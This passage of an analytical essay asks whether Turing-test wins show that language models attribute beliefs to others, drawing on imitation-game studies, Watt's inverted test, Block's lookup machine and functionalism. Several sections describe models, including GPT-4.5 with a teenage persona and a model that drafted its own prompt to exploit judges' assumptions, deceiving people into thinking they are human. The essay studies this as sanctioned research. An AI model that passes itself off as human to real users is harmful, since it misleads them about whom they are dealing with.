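When two machines talked to each other, readers labelled BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot, as human 67% of the time, but they labelled people in all-human conversations as human only 64% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5, a more capable model, did slightly worse than BlenderBot. Across the six tasks, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system passed as human and how well it scored on standard performance measures. If seeming human required a general grasp of what people think, more capable models should seem more human, but here they mostly didn't. However, much of the comparison involves old models,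 and a pleasant manner counts for more than understanding in fixed transcripts.

Readers can't follow up on a suspicious answer, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a small live test in which judges questioned a human and a machine. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time but could not do the same with LLaMA-3-70B when its safeguards were disabled. Asking questions helped much more against the older model than the newer one, as one would expect if judges mostly ask things that newer models answer well.

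### Is the persona only a trick?

Sceptics can dismiss the San Diego result as a matter of style. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and abilities with and without the persona, but the persona's slang, brevity and attitude raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. Judges mentioned style more than anything else when they explained their choices. Brevity also leaves a witness few opportunities to slip, since four replies of five words show the judge only twenty words.

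Jones and Bergen accept part of this but answer that tricks "cannot be the whole story". Each game sets the machine against a real person, so they argue that to succeed it must look more human than half of the real people it meets, not just plausibly human. Superficial tricks alone therefore could not make a model succeed, though it might still fail for superficial reasons.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because a machine can pass just by looking plausibly human. If the judge can't tell the two witnesses apart and has to guess, they will pick the machine half the time, which counts as a pass. This may be enough to explain LLaMa's 56%. Guessing doesn't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, but judges may have preferred its style. A polite 40-year-old who writes in full sentences may look more like a chatbot than a bored teenager does. Jones and Bergen concede that human witnesses might have matched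 the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Giving both witnesses this persona would show how much of the 73% came from the persona and how much from the model.

Still, the persona alone would not have been enough. LLaMa played the same character as GPT-4.5 and won considerably fewer of the five-minute games. A model playing a bored teenager still has to answer the judge's questions and stay consistent with what it said a minute earlier. ELIZA can't do this, and it lost more than three-quarters of its games even though some judges liked its rudeness. The persona seems to have worked because it stopped a competent conversationalist from sounding like an assistant. That competence is real, but the judges' questions hardly tested whether it included working out what other people believe.

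### Who worked out what judges expect?

The argument from deception depends on the witness anticipating what will reveal it as a machine. The basic prompt roughly tested that ability, since Jones and Bergen told the models the goal and left them to work out how to reach it. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa mostly could not work this out. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may have less of "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

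Jones and Bergen chose the persona for the models after trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study, so they had evidence of what real judges found convincing before the main experiment. The model then had to play the character, much as an actor can be funny with lines somebody else wrote.

The Finnish experiment complicates this picture because the model wrote its own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it in a few sentences and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed the persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It advised against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly approval and "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's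 answer. This removed one obvious clue, but they don't know how much it helped.

When asked, a model from the end of 2025 could say what gives a chatbot away, but it is unclear whether it would have used this knowledge unprompted. The San Diego models had to improvise during a live game, whereas the Finnish one was separately asked to plan, and Segersven and Henttonen did not test it without the plan. The difference between the two results may come from the newer model, the planning step, or both.

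Good advice about judges in general also doesn't show that the model was attributing beliefs to any of them. Many Finnish judges believed that machines can't write colloquial Finnish, and the model's instructions exploited that belief very effectively. But the model could have recommended everyday language because people chat that way, or because many people online complain that chatbots sound stiff. Copying how people write and anticipating what a judge will suspect lead to the same recommendation, and to the same replies in small talk, which is mostly what judges offered. A win in these games is therefore good evidence that a model can sustain an ordinary chat and pass as human, but only weak evidence that it mentalises.

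Bad replies are hard to interpret for the same reason. A witness that misses the joke about the dentist may not have understood what the judge was thinking, or it may be following the advice not to understand too quickly.

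## Does the test measure the machine's mentalising or the judge's?

A judge who reads "ouch, hope it wasn't too bad" and decides that a kind person typed it is mentalising. The witness may or may not have worked out how the judge felt. Every verdict in a Turing test depends partly on how readily the judge attributes a mind to the witness. A judge who does this too readily will pass a machine with no theory of mind, and a very suspicious judge may fail a machine that has one, or a person.

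### The ELIZA effect

Joseph Weizenbaum's computer program ELIZA played a psychotherapist talking to a patient. Many people who tried it credited it with understanding and empathy, as Rathi, Bergen and Jones recount in *Judging the Judges* (2025). Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

The sociologist Harry Collins used the term "interpretative asymmetry" for the way people repair a machine's faulty replies as they read them, while the machine cannot repair theirs. Suppose a user types "my brother never rings me", and a program that has only spotted the word "brother" answers "tell me more about your family". The user supplies a reason that makes the reply sensible, perhaps that therapists care about childhood.

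A judge can more easily explain a program's odd replies when they fit the character it imitates. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that used canned routines to imitate a patient with paranoia. Anyone who expects paranoia can explain an irrelevant or hostile reply as a symptom. When Colby claimed that PARRY had passed a kind of Turing test, Weizenbaum joked that he had a program that imitated an autistic infant. It ran on an electric typewriter, which only hummed, whatever anyone typed. *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (French, 2000) retells the joke as a warning against tests that restrict what judges may ask.

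The effect is weaker when people know that they may be talking to a machine. When Rathi and her co-authors had students read transcripts of Turing tests, the students recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. But a judge can correctly answer "machine" and still believe that the machine understood every word. ELIZA's low scores show that judges usually don't mistake it for a human, and they don't measure how often judges credit it with understanding.

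### What the judge brings to the test

*Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), by the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt, centres on the judge's mentalising. Watt argued that the test relies on "naive psychology", an evolved human ability to predict and understand what others do. Naive psychology is another name for theory of mind, and Watt later preferred the term "common-sense psychology".

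In his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) argues that people see a mind in something partly because of how it behaves, but also because of how it looks, how complex it seems and how much it resembles them. He cites a 1993 experiment by Eddy and colleagues, in which people attributed mental states more readily to some animals than to others, roughly in line with the old and false idea of an evolutionary ladder. Watt compares the experiment to a Turing test in which the judge can see the witness but has no time to interact with it.

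Turing's text channel hides the witness's body, but Watt doubted that it removes this kind of bias. He wrote that people in the 1990s expected a dumb machine at the other end of a text link, so the link itself would push a judge towards "machine". That expectation has probably changed, since people now routinely message their friends and the San Diego judges used a screen that looked like a messaging app. If it has, Watt's general point is stronger, because the same replies could have received a different verdict thirty years ago.

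Watt also disagreed with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wrote that facts about biology play no role in how he judges a pen-pal he has never seen. Watt thought that knowing a pen-pal is human does make a difference, but the judge in a Turing test has to start without that knowledge.

Watt then asked whether intelligence might be a joint property of the system, the observer and their interaction, rather than of the system alone.

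### Was this Turing's own view?

Turing wrote something similar in 1948, in the report that contains his chess game. He called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules it follows. In the next paragraph, Turing proposed the game against a paper machine as "a little experiment on these lines".

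Building on these paragraphs, Proudfoot argues in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that the 1950 game is the chess experiment without the restriction to chess. Turing begins both papers with much the same question, and all the objections he answers in 1948 return in 1950. On her reading, the chess experiment and the 1950 game are therefore based on the same idea, and whether a machine is intelligent depends in part on how observers respond to it.

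Philosophers call concepts of this kind response-dependent. "Funny" is an example, since a joke that could never amuse anybody would hardly be funny. Proudfoot uses the word "externalist", because whether the concept applies to a machine depends partly on something outside the machine.

Proudfoot criticises the philosopher James Moor, who treats passing the test as good evidence that a machine is intelligent, much as smoke is good evidence of fire. She replies that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no fact independent of observers that passing could be evidence for.

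But the 1948 passage is weaker support than she needs. Turing was describing when we *regard* something as intelligent, and we can be wrong about that. His 1950 comparison of the game to an oral examination also suggests that there is something about the machine to find out.

Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing and intelligence, her reading is hard to extend to theory of mind. In the invented exchange about the dentist and the soup, the witness either took into account that the other player still believed the dentist story or did not, however the judge reacts. If mentalising were response-dependent, a machine could lose its theory of mind without changing, because a judge had learned how it works. The judge's response is therefore at most evidence of mentalising, and Watt worries about how good that evidence is.

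### Putting the machine in the judge's seat

Watt proposed a version of the test in which the machine does the judging. His inverted test works like this:

1. Human judges play ordinary Turing tests against a range of machines. This sorts the machines into those that people can tell from a human and those that they can't.
2. The machine under test, the candidate, takes the judge's seat.
3. When both witnesses are human, the candidate should be unable to tell them apart.
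4. When one witness is a machine that fools people, it should fool the candidate too.
5. When one witness is a machine that people can spot, the candidate should spot it.

A candidate that does all this passes because it distinguishes people from machines the way people do. A perfect detector would fail at step 4 because it would catch machines that people miss. Watt wanted the candidate to attribute minds with "the same regularities and anomalies" as people, so it has to make the same mistakes they do.

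Watt knew that a candidate could pass steps 3 and 4 by guessing at random, since those steps require only that it can't tell any two witnesses apart. He thought step 5 was the real obstacle because it seemed to require all the background knowledge and skill that a witness needs to pass the ordinary test.

### Redundant, or too easy?

The journal *Psycoloquy* published Watt's article and several replies to it. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman summarise the replies in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (2000).

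Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued that the inverted test is redundant because the ordinary test already entails it. A judge in the ordinary test can ask anything, so they can test how well a witness recognises people by showing it two conversations and asking which one has a machine in it.

In his thesis, Watt had already accepted that a critical judge with no time limit should normally be able to detect common-sense psychology with the ordinary test. But he doubted that people can be that critical, because they so readily see minds in things. Later experiments give him some support. Neither the San Diego nor the Finnish researchers list a category for questions that ask the witness to assess another speaker, so judges may never ask such questions, even though the ordinary test allows them.

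French's reply is a stronger objection, because he described a program that would pass the inverted test without attributing a mental state to anybody. It relies on the "subcognitive" questions he had proposed for exposing computers. A researcher collects a long list of them, such as how good banana splits would be as medicine, or whether "blutch" or "farfaletta" is the prettier word. The researcher puts the list to a large sample of people and stores their average answers. In the test, the program asks both witnesses the same questions and names the one whose answers are closer to the stored averages as the human, which needs only a small statistics routine.

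By Watt's rule, this program might fail because it detects machines better than people do. French avoids the problem because he believed that only a machine with human experience of the world could pass a rigorous Turing test, so any machine that fooled people would also have to match the averages. But machines now fool casual judges who never mention banana splits, and French's program might catch some of those machines. A programmer could fix this by making the program ignore small differences from the averages, until it let through as many machines as human judges do. It would still have to be fooled by the same machines as human judges, which is harder to arrange but doesn't require a theory of mind either.

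French's approach also relies on machines answering these questions differently from people. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find humanlike answers by counting how often words occur together on 350 million web pages. French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that Turney's program failed on even simple questions. Language models learn far more from text than which words occur together, so we can infer little about them from its failure.

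Statistical detectors can tell machine text from human text without working out what the author thought. They rely on language models' tendency to produce more predictable text than people do. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, report that one detector, a small language model, was 90% accurate on text by GPT-4. Detectors do worse in some settings and misclassify some human writing as machine-written, but their successes show that telling humans from machines is not in itself a sign of theory of mind.

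Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes wanted AI researchers to give up all imitation games, inverted or not. They granted that Watt had a point about naive psychology, but noted that the judge in Turing's original game is trying to tell a man from a woman, and so isn't thinking about how people differ from machines. If nobody mentioned that a machine was playing, the judge's ideas about machines wouldn't affect the verdict, but the judge's ideas about men and women would. Collins proposed testing instead whether a machine can repair human errors as people repair a machine's. In his Editing Test, the machine corrects passages of faulty English, and he expected a program that could do this as well as people to have solved "the deep problem of AI". Language models now do such editing routinely, and few people would say that it settles whether they understand other minds.

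### GPT-4o as a judge

Rathi, Bergen and Jones tried a version of Watt's test on a language model. They first ran 616 live games in which 111 students took turns as judge or witness, and each judge questioned a single witness for up to five minutes. The witness was a machine in 395 games and a human in 221. The machines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which played under nine different prompts. Another 50 students from the same population then each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. Finally, GPT-4o judged the same transcripts with the same instructions. Unlike the candidate in Watt's test, GPT-4o could not ask its own questions when judging.

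| Judge | Correct overall | Correct about humans | Correct about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Transcript readers | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 25% |

Live judges did not do significantly better than readers, although they could choose their questions and see how long the witness took to reply. In the 2024 study, where the readers and the live judges came from different populations, the gap had been about 16 points. Rathi and her co-authors suggest that the gap was small in 2025 because the judges may not have known which questions would be revealing, or because the models may be good enough to answer convincingly.

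Because 64% of the witnesses were machines, a judge who always answered "machine" would have matched the live judges' overall score. Averaging the last two columns removes this distortion and gives 65.5% for live judges, 63% for readers and 58.5% for GPT-4o. On this measure GPT-4o is still the worst judge, but by a smaller margin. It could tell humans from machines to some extent, but it was strongly biased towards "human", which it answered for 81% of the transcripts.

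Watt's question, however, is whether the candidate agrees with people, right or wrong. Rathi and her co-authors measured this with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "human". Two judges who each answer "human" half the time would agree on about half the cases by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

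Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 between GPT-4o and the live judges and 0.27 between GPT-4o and the readers' consensus. Agreement was higher among people, at 0.43 between live judges and readers and 0.54 among the readers. GPT-4o therefore did not distinguish humans from machines as people did, except in the easiest case, ELIZA, which it recognised as a machine 84% of the time, about as often as the readers did.

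Watt had worried that a candidate might have an unfair advantage if it had to tell a human from a copy of itself. GPT-4o was almost in this position as the judge, since most of the machine witnesses were GPT-4o under various prompts, but it had no such advantage. It took a witness prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes for human 95% of the time, more often than it did the real humans. GPT-4o was much more likely than people to give perfect grammar and politeness as reasons for answering "machine", and an informal tone or humour as reasons for answering "human", so the sloppy witness fit its criteria for a human.

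The older models in the 2024 study erred in a different direction. On 500 transcripts, half of them with human witnesses, GPT-3.5 was right 31% of the time and GPT-4 was right 36% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so they were detecting some real difference but labelling it the wrong way round. GPT-4 judged real people to be human only 35% of the time, but judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 71% of the time. When the researchers showed it 50 transcripts in a row and kept its earlier verdicts in view, its accuracy rose to 58%, or 29 out of 50. That sample is too small to show much, but a model may judge better when it can compare witnesses.

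GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models have appeared since. Its results show that a model can converse fluently and still be a poor judge, but they don't show that later models are poor judges too.

### Whose verdicts should the machine match?

Rathi and her co-authors doubt that Watt's standard means much even for a better judge. People agreed with one another only moderately and often had different reasons for their verdicts, so it is unclear whose verdicts a machine should match. The test could instead require the candidate to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, which GPT-4o would also fail to do. This partly answers the objection, because the candidate wouldn't have to match any particular person.

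Watt's test replaces the credulous human judge with a machine, but still uses human verdicts as the standard. A candidate that met this requirement would therefore have matched verdicts that rest largely on style. Readers gave an informal tone as a reason for "human" and excessive formality as a reason for "machine". Somebody who learned those two rules could agree with the readers fairly often without considering what any witness believed or wanted.

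GPT-4o also did far better as a witness than as a judge. Transcript readers took the informal GPT-4o witness for human 84% of the time and the real students 73% of the time. If both roles depended mainly on theory of mind, it would be odd for one model to do so well as a witness and so badly as a judge. Part of the explanation is that researchers wrote the winning prompt, so the witness benefited from their ideas about what judges expect.

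Judging also takes knowledge of machines. Someone from 1950 with an excellent understanding of other people would probably be a poor judge today, because they wouldn't know what a chatbot sounds like or that people can tell one to misspell words. They could fail the inverted test despite having a theory of mind, whereas French's program could pass it without one.

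## Is there more to mentalising than behaving as if one does it?

Even if a witness correctly answered the soup question and every other question a judge could ask about what somebody thinks, we could still ask whether it worked out other people's thoughts or only behaved as if it did. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have denied that there is any difference.

### Ryle, Skinner and Dennett

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that mental words name hidden events that cause what people do. To call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something hit it, not to describe an event inside it. Ryle thought that much of our talk about minds describes dispositions like this. On this view, to say that Anna understands her brother is to say that she would change the subject when he goes quiet, hide his present where he won't look, and know when he is joking. Ryle compared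 people who look for something more than such dispositions to a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

On this view, a machine with all the right dispositions would mentalise. But those dispositions would have to cover conversations that nobody will ever have, as well as behaviour such as hiding presents, which no typed conversation tests.

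Shieber illustrates the disagreement with two accusations of faking. It makes sense to accuse Peter of faking a cold when he coughs and stays in bed, because a cold is a hidden infection that causes the symptoms. But it is silly to accuse Pietro of faking fluency when he has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, because talking like that is what fluency is. Ryle thinks understanding other people is like fluency.

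The psychologist B. F. Skinner was also a behaviourist, but he wanted to predict and control behaviour rather than analyse the meaning of mental words. His science would do this from an organism's surroundings and from which of its past actions were rewarded. He accepted that people have private thoughts but refused to treat them as the causes of what people do. If a machine passed the Turing test, a follower of Skinner would ask how training had shaped its replies, and would think that "it mentalises" adds nothing to the answer. The follower would say the same about the judge, so Skinner's programme gives no reason to credit the machine with theory of mind or to deny that it has one.

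According to Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour reliably and well. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, since following its circuits would take far too long. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Dennett avoids crediting thermometers with beliefs by requiring the attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

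On Dennett's view, a machine that passes the Turing test mentalises if an observer can predict its replies only by asking what it thinks the judge believes. The persona of a bored teenager in San Diego is a less clear case, because an observer could predict many of its replies just by knowing that it gives short, casual answers.

Rapaport has a similar view of language models. We judge people by what they say and do, without examining how their neurons fire, and he thinks a Turing test judge should treat a machine the same way. He doesn't call himself a behaviourist, since he accepts that inner processing exists, but he thinks this processing matters to the verdict only when it produces bad output.

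### One chat and a disposition

Even a behaviourist should not be convinced by a single successful chat. A disposition to converse sensibly consists of an enormous number of conditional facts of the form "if the judge typed this, the witness would reply with that", and one chat checks only a handful of them. The witness may have succeeded because the questions were easy, and the way to find out is to test it again with harder ones.

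A bad chat is also weak evidence that a system can't mentalise, for the same reason. A person who misreads one question can still understand people, just as a brittle glass can survive a fall.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first made the behaviourist position as strong as he could and then tried to refute it. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever, so his argument extends easily to mentalising. He improved the behaviourist definition in stages:

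1. The crudest version defines an intelligent system as one that passes the Turing test. This makes the test infallible by definition.
2. The next version requires only a disposition to pass, which allows for lucky passes and unlucky failures. But whether a machine thinks would still depend on how gullible judges are.
3. Block therefore removed the judge. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence, though he doubted that anybody could.
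4. Finally he replaced the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person, or one who is pretending to be stupid, isn't disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to do so.

Conversational intelligence is then the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, whatever they may be.

This definition survives the objections that defeated other behaviourist theories, including one about perfect actors. A good enough actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain can't be a disposition to show those signs. But it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake understanding other people, because to keep up the pretence whatever the question, the actor would have to work out what other people think.

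Block then described a machine that keeps up the pretence without working anything out. A person can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A vast team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour.

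This machine has the capacity the definition requires, but Block thought it obviously has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block allowed that something could think without working the way people do. He imagined friendly Martians who share our commerce, journals and films but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thought calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, fetching them from a store, is not thinking.

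He also argued that this fits how we already judge people. A man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly in both games, but once we learn the trick, we stop crediting him with the moves. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing test judges, passing each one's messages to the other. Each judge would think the program mentalises very well, because its replies come from the other judge.

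### A stored answer about a false belief

Suppose a judge types to Block's machine: "My sister left her keys on the hook and went out. I've moved them to the drawer. Where will she look when she gets back?" The machine finds a recorded conversation that begins this way and types the next line, "The hook, and then she'll blame you."

The judge suspects a canned answer and changes the story so that the sister rang while she was out and the judge told her about the drawer. The machine finds a different recording and types, "The drawer, unless she wasn't listening." If the judge kept changing the story, the machine would still answer correctly every time. The soup question wouldn't help either, since the tape also holds every conversation that contains it.

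By Ryle's standard, at least as it applies to conversation, the machine understands the sister. But nothing in it represents her, her keys or what she saw. In the machine, the two stories are only different strings of letters at different places on the tape. The programmer worked out where she would look when writing the line. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) accepts that a robot of this kind could pass a false belief task, but denies that this invalidates behavioural tests. Psychologists use them to find out about inner processing, which is what Block thought mattered, and a test can be good evidence even if it would not detect every imaginable impostor.

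### How large the machine would be

An exchange of 200 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, allows at most

10,000²⁰⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰

different strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10⁷²⁰ conversations.

That is an upper limit, because most of these strings are gibberish. Shieber uses the information theorist Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per letter, or five per word, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. On that estimate, 200 words of normal English allow about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or 10³⁰¹. Block also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's words. If the judge types half of the 200 words, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ branches, which is still 10⁷⁰ for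 every atom in the observable universe.

The numbers are much larger for longer tests. Block considered an hour-long test of 100 sentences and put the number of strings at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) lets the judge type up to 85 words per turn and estimates that a single turn allows about 10³⁶⁷ different messages. Over fifty turns, the tree would have more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes.

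### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were making a claim about what "intelligent" means, and a coherent counterexample can refute such a claim even if it is physically impossible. For example, the idea of a unicorn is enough to show that "one-horned animal" doesn't mean "rhinoceros", although unicorns don't exist.

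This reply works against Ryle, whose claim was about mental concepts, but not obviously against Turing, who said he was not offering a definition. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed only the claim that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. A machine that can't exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim.

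Block also suggested that a smaller machine might be feasible. People in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could get by with a few stored trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. Its vocabulary could also be limited to the 850 words of Basic English, but that doesn't help much, since it still allows up to 10⁵⁸⁶ different 200-word strings. Using tricks might help more, but it would change the argument.

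McDermott gives the example of a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and promises to ask about it later. Instead of storing a separate tree for every possible name, a programmer can reserve a memory location for the name and fill it in during the conversation. This saves a lot of space, but the machine no longer just looks things up.

The same happens with the sister's keys. To avoid storing every version of the story, a programmer could record where the keys are separately from where the sister thinks they are, and update the second only when she sees or hears something new. The program would then track a false belief, if only in a simple way. Adding tricks can shrink Block's machine, but some of the most useful ones look like rudimentary mentalising, so it becomes less obvious that the machine does no mentalising.

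### Catching a memoriser with random questions

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that a short Turing test would expose any real machine that relied on memorised answers. He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering random questions. Suppose somebody claims they can tell apart two enormous networks that look identical to everyone else. A sceptic secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks which it was. A bluffer would have a one in two chance of guessing right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row.

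A test cannot give the sceptic a logical proof, but a long enough test can make the chance of error as small as desired. Shieber applies this to the capacity to converse. Suppose that a witness can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and that a judge tries it on 100 drawn at random. By his calculation, the chance that it handles three-quarters of the sample is at most about one in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance falls to about one in 10²⁷.

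These figures hold only if the judge draws from the whole range of possible conversations, and real judges don't. In San Diego they mostly made small talk. A thousand such games would show that a witness can handle small talk, but would give little evidence of how it handles false beliefs. Shieber makes a related point about demonstrations. An onlooker can't know whether the questioner kept to subjects the programmers had prepared for, so a transcript may convince the questioner and rightly leave the onlooker in doubt.

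Shieber then asks how long a conversation a memorising machine could sustain. The number of conversations it must store doubles with each extra bit of length, so even a huge store covers only short ones. He put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberate overestimate. A table of that size covers conversations of about 670 bits, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe's capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger than his estimate, the limit would be only about 800 words.

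In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also took into account the time signals need to travel to and from a distant store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of speech. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

A typical conversation in the five-minute San Diego games had eight messages. At ten words a message, that is 80 words, which is too short to rule out a lookup table the size of the universe but long enough to rule out one a mile in radius. This again assumes that the judge might have typed anything. If the judge typed only common greetings and complaints about the weather, a modest table would be enough to last the five minutes.

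Shieber's argument rules out one rival explanation for a machine's passing the test, that it has memorised its replies. He doesn't claim to have shown that passing is enough for intelligence.

### What finite questioning can settle

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove that no finite interrogation can settle what a system would do in every case. Suppose an observer can ask a sealed box any finite number of yes-or-no questions, and must then say whether it answers every question of some kind correctly. If the observer approves a box, we can build a second one that gives the same answers to those questions but answers an unasked question wrongly. The observer would approve the second box too, and be wrong. An observer who never approves any box will be wrong about one that is always right.

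The same is true of people, since everything we have heard from a friend is finite. Maguire and colleagues conclude that questioning can't decide whether something is intelligent, but it can test for intelligence, as a good examination tests a student's knowledge. Such an examination has questions that nobody could predict, covers many parts of the subject, and makes later answers depend on earlier ones, so the only practical way to pass is to know the subject. By this standard, the two versions of the story about the keys make good questions, especially if the judge adds new details.

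Repeated testing of this kind can make us confident that a system would correctly answer questions we haven't asked, and a follower of Ryle needs nothing more to say that it mentalises. This doesn't meet Block's objection, because his machine would also answer those questions correctly.

Block's argument therefore survives only as a point about concepts. If his machine doesn't mentalise, then mentalising is not the same thing as having the right conversational dispositions, however reliably the two occur together in practice. *Understanding AI* (2024) similarly concludes that such a machine is at best logically possible, but that this possibility means behavioural methods can never completely rule out a system that talks sensibly and understands nothing.

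Some of Block's opponents have conceded part of this. Dennett told him he would add a condition to the behaviourist definition to exclude systems whose search grows explosively with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) likewise compares what a system can do with the storage it needs, which gives a giant table a score of practically zero. Block's answer to Dennett applies to both proposals. How much a machine stores and how it searches are internal facts, so anyone who adds such a condition has accepted that behaviour alone isn't enough.

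McDermott makes a different objection, that the machine might have a mind. Suppose somebody writes a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure then speeds it up by working out every reply in advance and storing the results in a table. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that we should credit both with the same mental states. This seems too generous in the case of the keys. If anything worked out where the sister would look, it did so while the procedure was filling the table, and the finished machine only looks up the result. But McDermott is right that Block's verdict rests on an intuition about a machine larger than the universe, and few people's intuitions about such a machine are reliable.

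### Is a language model a lookup machine?

Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers "like a thought experiment come to life". Some sceptics see language models as real versions of Block's machine, fetching or stitching together what people have already written.

Shieber's arithmetic shows that a model can't be a table of all possible conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed a Turing test in San Diego, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits. A table of that size could cover every conversation only up to eight or nine words long, but the model conversed with judges for five minutes. It also computes its replies a word or part of a word at a time, even to messages that nobody had sent before, so nobody wrote them in advance.

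*Representation in large language models* (2025) cites work by Henighan and colleagues showing that large networks can store individual training examples as well as general patterns. The paper still finds the lookup view highly implausible for the abilities it examines, but adds that good test performance doesn't strictly rule it out. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on research into the internal computations that produce models' answers, and argues that the findings make the comparison with Block's machine increasingly untenable.

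So whether a model looks up its answer may depend on the question. It may well recall the answer to the Sally and Anne story, which probably appears many times in its training data, but it has to compute an answer to a new story about a sister and her keys. Computing an answer is not necessarily mentalising, though. A model could have learned the rule that people look for things where they last left them. This rule gives the right answer about the sister without any reference to what she believes, but it gives the wrong answer if she has rung home and learned that the keys were moved.

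## What would functionalists want to find inside the machine?

Sensible answers alone don't show that a machine mentalises, because Block's lookup machine would give them too. Functionalists say that the machine also needs internal states that play the right causal roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism holds that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in its system, not what it is made of. That role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Similarly, a clock is a clock whether it keeps time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal.

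Functionalism differs from Ryle's behaviourism in defining mental states partly by their relations to other mental states. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourists place no conditions on internal states, so they must attribute mental states to some systems that functionalists would say lack them. His lookup machine is one such system, since none of its states stands for anybody's belief.

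### The role of one belief attribution

Suppose Ann puts a key in a drawer and goes out, and her brother Tom then moves it to a jar. A system that follows these events should represent Ann as believing that the key is in the drawer. A functionalist would define that state by its role:

1. Evidence about what Ann has seen or heard produces the state. If the system learns that Tom moved the key behind her back, the state stays. If it learns that Tom then rang to tell her, the state goes.
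2. The state combines with representations of what Ann wants. If she wants to drive somewhere, the system expects her to open the drawer. If she wants to keep the key from Tom, it expects her to keep him away from the drawer.
3. The state affects what the system says and does. Asked where Ann thinks the key is, the system answers "in the drawer". If it is trying to help her, it mentions the jar.
4. The state stays separate from the system's own belief about the key. If Tom moves the key again, from the jar to a shelf, the system's own belief changes and the one it attributes to Ann does not. When the system needs the key itself, it looks on the shelf.

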